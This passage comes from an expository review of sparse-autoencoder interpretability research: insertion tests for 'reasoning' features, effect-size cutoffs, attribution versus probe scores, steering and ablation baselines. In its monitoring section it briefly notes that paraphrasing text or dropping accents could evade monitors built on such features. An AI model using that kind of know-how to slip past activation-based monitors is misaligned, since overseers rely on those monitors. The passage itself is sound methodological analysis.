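The cutoff matters a lot. For a feature that is inactive on unaltered passages and fires at a fixed strength, an insertion effect of 0.2 means the inserted tokens activate it in only 2% of passages. At a cutoff of 0.5, most candidates still responded to inserted tokens in 10 of the 14 main configurations, but in none of the Gemma 2 ones.

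At one layer of Gemma-3-4B, inserted tokens raised activation by an average d of 1.41, more than the 0.89 that separated reasoning from web text. In the Gemma 2 models, the insertion effect was only 34% to 44% as large as the difference between reasoning and web text. These comparisons are rough because the standard deviations differ, but they suggest that a few words explain the association much better in some models than in others.

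Unaltered text is also a lenient baseline, because inserting three words makes a passage odd as well as adding a cue. Inserting random words, or the words that most strongly activate another feature, would show how much of the effect comes from the particular tokens.

### Classifying features by d and p together

The study sorts candidate features by effect size and significance. A feature is "token-driven" if the insertion effect has d ≥ 0.8 and p < 0.01, "partially token-driven" if d is between 0.5 and 0.8 with p < 0.01, and "weakly token-driven" if d is between 0.2 and 0.5 with p < 0.05. It is "context-dependent" if d < 0.2 or p ≥ 0.05, which the researchers describe as a negligible effect.

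The classification depends only on effect size, because every feature that reaches one of the size cutoffs also passes the matching significance test. With 500 passages in each group, t is about d × √250, so a d of 0.2 gives a t of 3.2 and a p-value of about 0.002.

Taking the best of eight insertion methods biases d upwards, but not by enough to matter here. A feature that didn't respond to any insertion would have less than a 1% chance of reaching a d of 0.2.

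The rule is more questionable when it treats p ≥ 0.05 as evidence of a negligible effect. With only 20 passages per group, a d of 0.5 would have a p-value of about 0.12. The rule would classify that effect as negligible, even though its 95% confidence interval, about −0.13 to 1.13, includes very large effects.

The mistake matters little in this study. With 500 passages per group, a non-significant d must lie within 0.12 of zero, and the upper end of its 95% interval can't be much above 0.25. Context-dependent features also went on to further tests, so the label was not the final judgment on them. An equivalence test would still be a better rule to copy. Researchers could then conclude that the true effect is below 0.2 only if the observed d were below about 0.10, and they would count features between 0.10 and 0.20 as undecided.

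### Paraphrases and counterexamples

The researchers then examined up to 20 context-dependent features from each configuration, 248 in total across the main configurations. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top tokens and some reasoning passages that strongly activated it, and asked for a hypothesis about what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote non-reasoning texts that fitted the hypothesis and paraphrased the reasoning passages, keeping their meaning but changing their style.

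A non-reasoning text counted as a false positive if it raised the feature's activation above half of its maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search produced five candidates of each kind per round and stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if it had three valid examples of each.

One feature fired on solutions that broke a problem into parts. It also fired on instructions for packing china, with the plates wrapped "separately" and the cups cushioned "individually". It did not fire on a paraphrased calculation of the time from half past ten to noon. Gemini's conclusion was that the feature detects words about handling things one at a time.

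None of the 248 features met the criteria, and Gemini classified 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. None of the features the researchers examined in the other eight configurations met them either.

This is good evidence that the label "reasoning" was too generous for these features. But the test checks for a few failures and does not estimate how often the features fail. With up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample, Gemini could probably find three of each for many features that people accept as tracking a concept. The French neuron in Pythia fires on French names in English text, so it might well fail a similar test. Running the test on features with well-established labels would show how strict it is.

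Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. Planning how to pack china is arguably a simple kind of reasoning. One paraphrase turned a passage of deliberation into a list of uses for machine learning in healthcare, and a feature that stops activating on it may be responding correctly to the loss of the reasoning.

The study also offers a mathematical reason why SAEs might prefer cues. It models an activation on reasoning text as

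h = a·v₁ + b·g,

where v₁ is a fixed direction for a cue such as "wait", and g varies randomly over k − 1 other directions as the reasoning is worded differently. An SAE's penalty on total activation shrinks every coordinate by a fixed amount, λ/2, and sets the small ones to zero. Suppose a and b are both 1, there are 100 varying directions and λ/2 is 0.2. The cue has a coordinate of 1, which shrinks to 0.8. The varying coordinates have a standard deviation of only 0.1, so few of them survive. The SAE keeps 64% of the cue's squared length and about 1% of the rest, although the two parts started out equal.

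The result depends on the assumption that the cue is the only thing all reasoning passages share. If the model also had one fixed direction for reasoning itself, the SAE could keep it as easily as it keeps the direction for "wait".

### How well discovery scores predict interventions

The remaining claim is that a feature affects the output. Guo and colleagues tested whether the scores researchers use to find features also predict the effect of changing them. They considered correlations, rank tests, differences between class means, linear probe coefficients, and FDFI, an importance measure that accounts for correlated features. The outcome was the log-probability that the model gave to the right answer in 11 tasks, such as naming capitals and subtracting two-digit numbers.

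They compared these scores with the intervention attribution,

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)],

where H is the model's activations, Δ(H) is the change that the intervention makes to them and F is the output. The gradient ∇F gives the sensitivity of the output to a small change in each activation. Multiplying it by the intended change and averaging over prompts gives an estimate of the intervention's effect, at the cost of one backward pass per prompt.

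An association can't replace this calculation. Suppose two activations are equal on every natural prompt, and the output copies the second. The first activation predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, but changing it alone doesn't affect the output. Because the two never differ in the data, no score computed from natural activations and outputs can be used to tell which one affects the output. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which applies whenever an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they don't vary across natural prompts, unless something else is known about the model's response.

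They fitted linear probes to features from four models and used the coefficients to predict the effect of steering (adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations). The median attribution was 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe coefficient, so the coefficients overstated the effect by a factor of roughly 20 to 35.

Noise accounts for part of that factor. Each comparison group had at most 11 prompts, so the coefficients were erratic and often too large. In a simulation where the true coefficient equalled the attribution, noise alone reduced the median ratio to between 7% and 23%. For every model, the observed ratio was lower than in any of 20,000 simulations, so the gap is real but smaller than the raw factor. For individual features, the difference was significant in 227 of 756 cases.

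Guo and colleagues also switched off single features. When this changed the output, the gradient had predicted the sign of the change correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, but the probe used only the last token of the prompt and often predicted exactly zero for features that fired elsewhere, and the researchers counted each zero as a wrong sign.

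The choice of score also affected which features looked important. Attribution ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first in 16 of the 28 combinations of model and task, compared with 3 for FDFI and 1 for the probe coefficient. The researchers also used each score to choose up to ten features per task, then switched them off on new prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in every combination. Attribution's advantage over FDFI was less consistent, and on Gemma-2-2B the FDFI sets had the larger average effect.

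Attribution measures the effect of a very small change, so its near-perfect agreement with very small steering steps is close to guaranteed. But when the step was five times the feature's maximum activation, the error was more than half the size of the predicted effect for 65% to 74% of the features FDFI selected.

These results show that the association between a feature's activations and the model's answers is a poor guide to the effect of an intervention. The study has no concept labels, so it leaves open whether the features respond to the concepts they are named after. Guo and colleagues recommend discovery scores for finding candidates.

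### Clear descriptions and unreliable effects

A feature that people can describe accurately might still be easier to control than one they can't. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this with 90 SAEs of five types, trained on three language models at six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by testing automatically written feature descriptions on new texts. To score steering, they had a language model give the steered text separate ratings from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently, then took the harmonic mean of the three.

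Kendall's tau between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means that, across all pairs of SAEs, the more interpretable one was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Some of this weak link may come from sparsity. Among SAEs with the same sparsity, the average tau was 0.17, with an interval that included zero. Tau was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs and slightly negative for the two densest groups. These figures compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the clearly described features within one SAE steer better than the obscure ones.

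Wang and colleagues then selected the features whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised average steering scores from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, still low on a scale that goes up to 2. They report that the link with interpretability disappeared after selection, with a tau of −0.07. However, this tau uses each SAE's percentage improvement, not its final score. An SAE that goes from 0.10 to 0.20 improves by 100%, while one that goes from 0.30 to 0.45 improves by only 50% but still steers much better. The conclusion that interpretability is irrelevant for the best steering features therefore doesn't follow.

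A feature with a clear causal role may still have different effects in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed single features from Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts each and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed. If a feature acted as a simple control, these changes would point in much the same direction across contexts.

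Of 10,632 features that helped control which country the model associates with a city and were active in enough contexts to analyse, only 25 had effects in one consistent direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the type of SAE, showed some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. Of 239 features linked to copying or looking up something in the prompt, three had a consistent direction.

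Hoang and colleagues point out that this variation is expected of a feature that helps with copying, which has to raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Its role is the same in both prompts, but its effect on the output differs. A variable effect is therefore a problem for steering but only weak evidence that the feature is mislabeled. The counts also depend on the cutoffs for a consistent direction, which the researchers describe as reporting rules, not universal constants.

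### Tracking and monitoring without causal effects

The usual reply to this evidence is that tracking is a claim about inputs, and this is right where the evidence concerns effects. If a feature fires on French in every context that anyone can devise and on nothing else, it tracks French even if switching it off changes nothing, so the studies of attribution, steering and removal are irrelevant to the claim. But the reply doesn't support a claim of tracking for the accent feature, which responds to the wrong property of the input.

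For some purposes even that doesn't matter. A company that wants to route French messages to French-speaking staff needs a feature that predicts French in the messages it receives. The accent feature flags 90% of the French messages and 2% of the English ones, which may be good enough.

The company does need future messages to resemble the ones it tested. If a third of French customers started to write on keyboards without accents, the feature's recall would fall from 90% to 60%. If French and English messages were equally common, its precision would fall only from 98% to 97%, so staff who checked only the flagged messages would notice almost no change. Anyone could also evade the monitor by leaving out the accents. A monitor based on the reasoning features would have a similar weakness, because paraphrases that kept the reasoning could stop those features from activating.

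Knowing what a feature responds to is also useful for monitoring, because it helps predict when the association will stop holding. A monitor needs this knowledge if it must handle new kinds of text or people trying to evade it, but not if it runs on stable data and both flagged and unflagged messages are checked regularly.

### Features that partly track a concept

Strict criteria can also reject features that respond partly to a concept. The reasoning study acknowledges that its results don't rule out features that mix verbal cues with some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning that is spread over many features. For example, a feature might fire weakly on every "therefore" and strongly on a "therefore" that completes an argument. It would fail the insertion test if the weak firings were frequent enough, even though it isn't just a word detector.

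Researchers could measure how much of an association a confound explains instead of deciding between "genuine" and "confound". Suppose a feature has a d of 0.9 between reasoning and ordinary passages. They could compare the reasoning passages with ordinary passages that contain the same stock phrases. If d falls to 0, the phrases explain the whole association. If it falls to 0.4, the feature responds to something beyond those phrases, which may be reasoning or another unmatched cue. Likewise, reporting the share of paraphrases that stop a feature from activating would be more informative than reporting that three do.

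### Interventions need baselines too

An intervention gives stronger evidence about causes than an association does, but researchers still have to interpret the resulting number. For example, in the reasoning study's small steering experiment, the researchers added three of the top features to Gemma-3-12B at twice their maximum activation. They described the effect on accuracy as minimal changes or declines.

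| Feature steered | AIME (mathematics competition) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

A fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is not minimal, but it doesn't show that feature 1053 matters for reasoning, because adding any large vector to a model's activations can damage its answers. The fall still needs to be compared with the effect of adding vectors of the same size in random directions.

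Hoang and colleagues did include such a control. They chose sets of 4 to 78 features that were active in nearly all examples of a task, switched each set off and measured accuracy on questions the model had originally answered correctly. They then did the same with 20 random sets of equally active features. The table shows the weakest and the strongest of their 12 results.

| Task and type of SAE | Accuracy without the selected features | Accuracy without random features | p-value for the selected features |
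|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a sequence, ReLU | 95.7% | 98.3% | < 10⁻³⁰⁰ |
| Completing a rule, Matryoshka | 17.9% | 92.1% | < 10⁻³⁰⁰ |

The p-values are the same for accuracy losses of 4.3 and 82.1 percentage points. Because the test included only questions that the model had answered correctly, accuracy could not rise, and every changed answer was evidence against the null hypothesis. Each task had 50,000 examples. If the test used all of them, five new errors would have been enough for p < 0.05, and about 1,000 errors, or 2%, would have been enough for a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰. Switching off random features also reduced accuracy significantly in all 12 cases. Switching off the selected features reduced accuracy by 2.6 points more than switching off the random sets in the copying task, and by 74 points more in the rule task.
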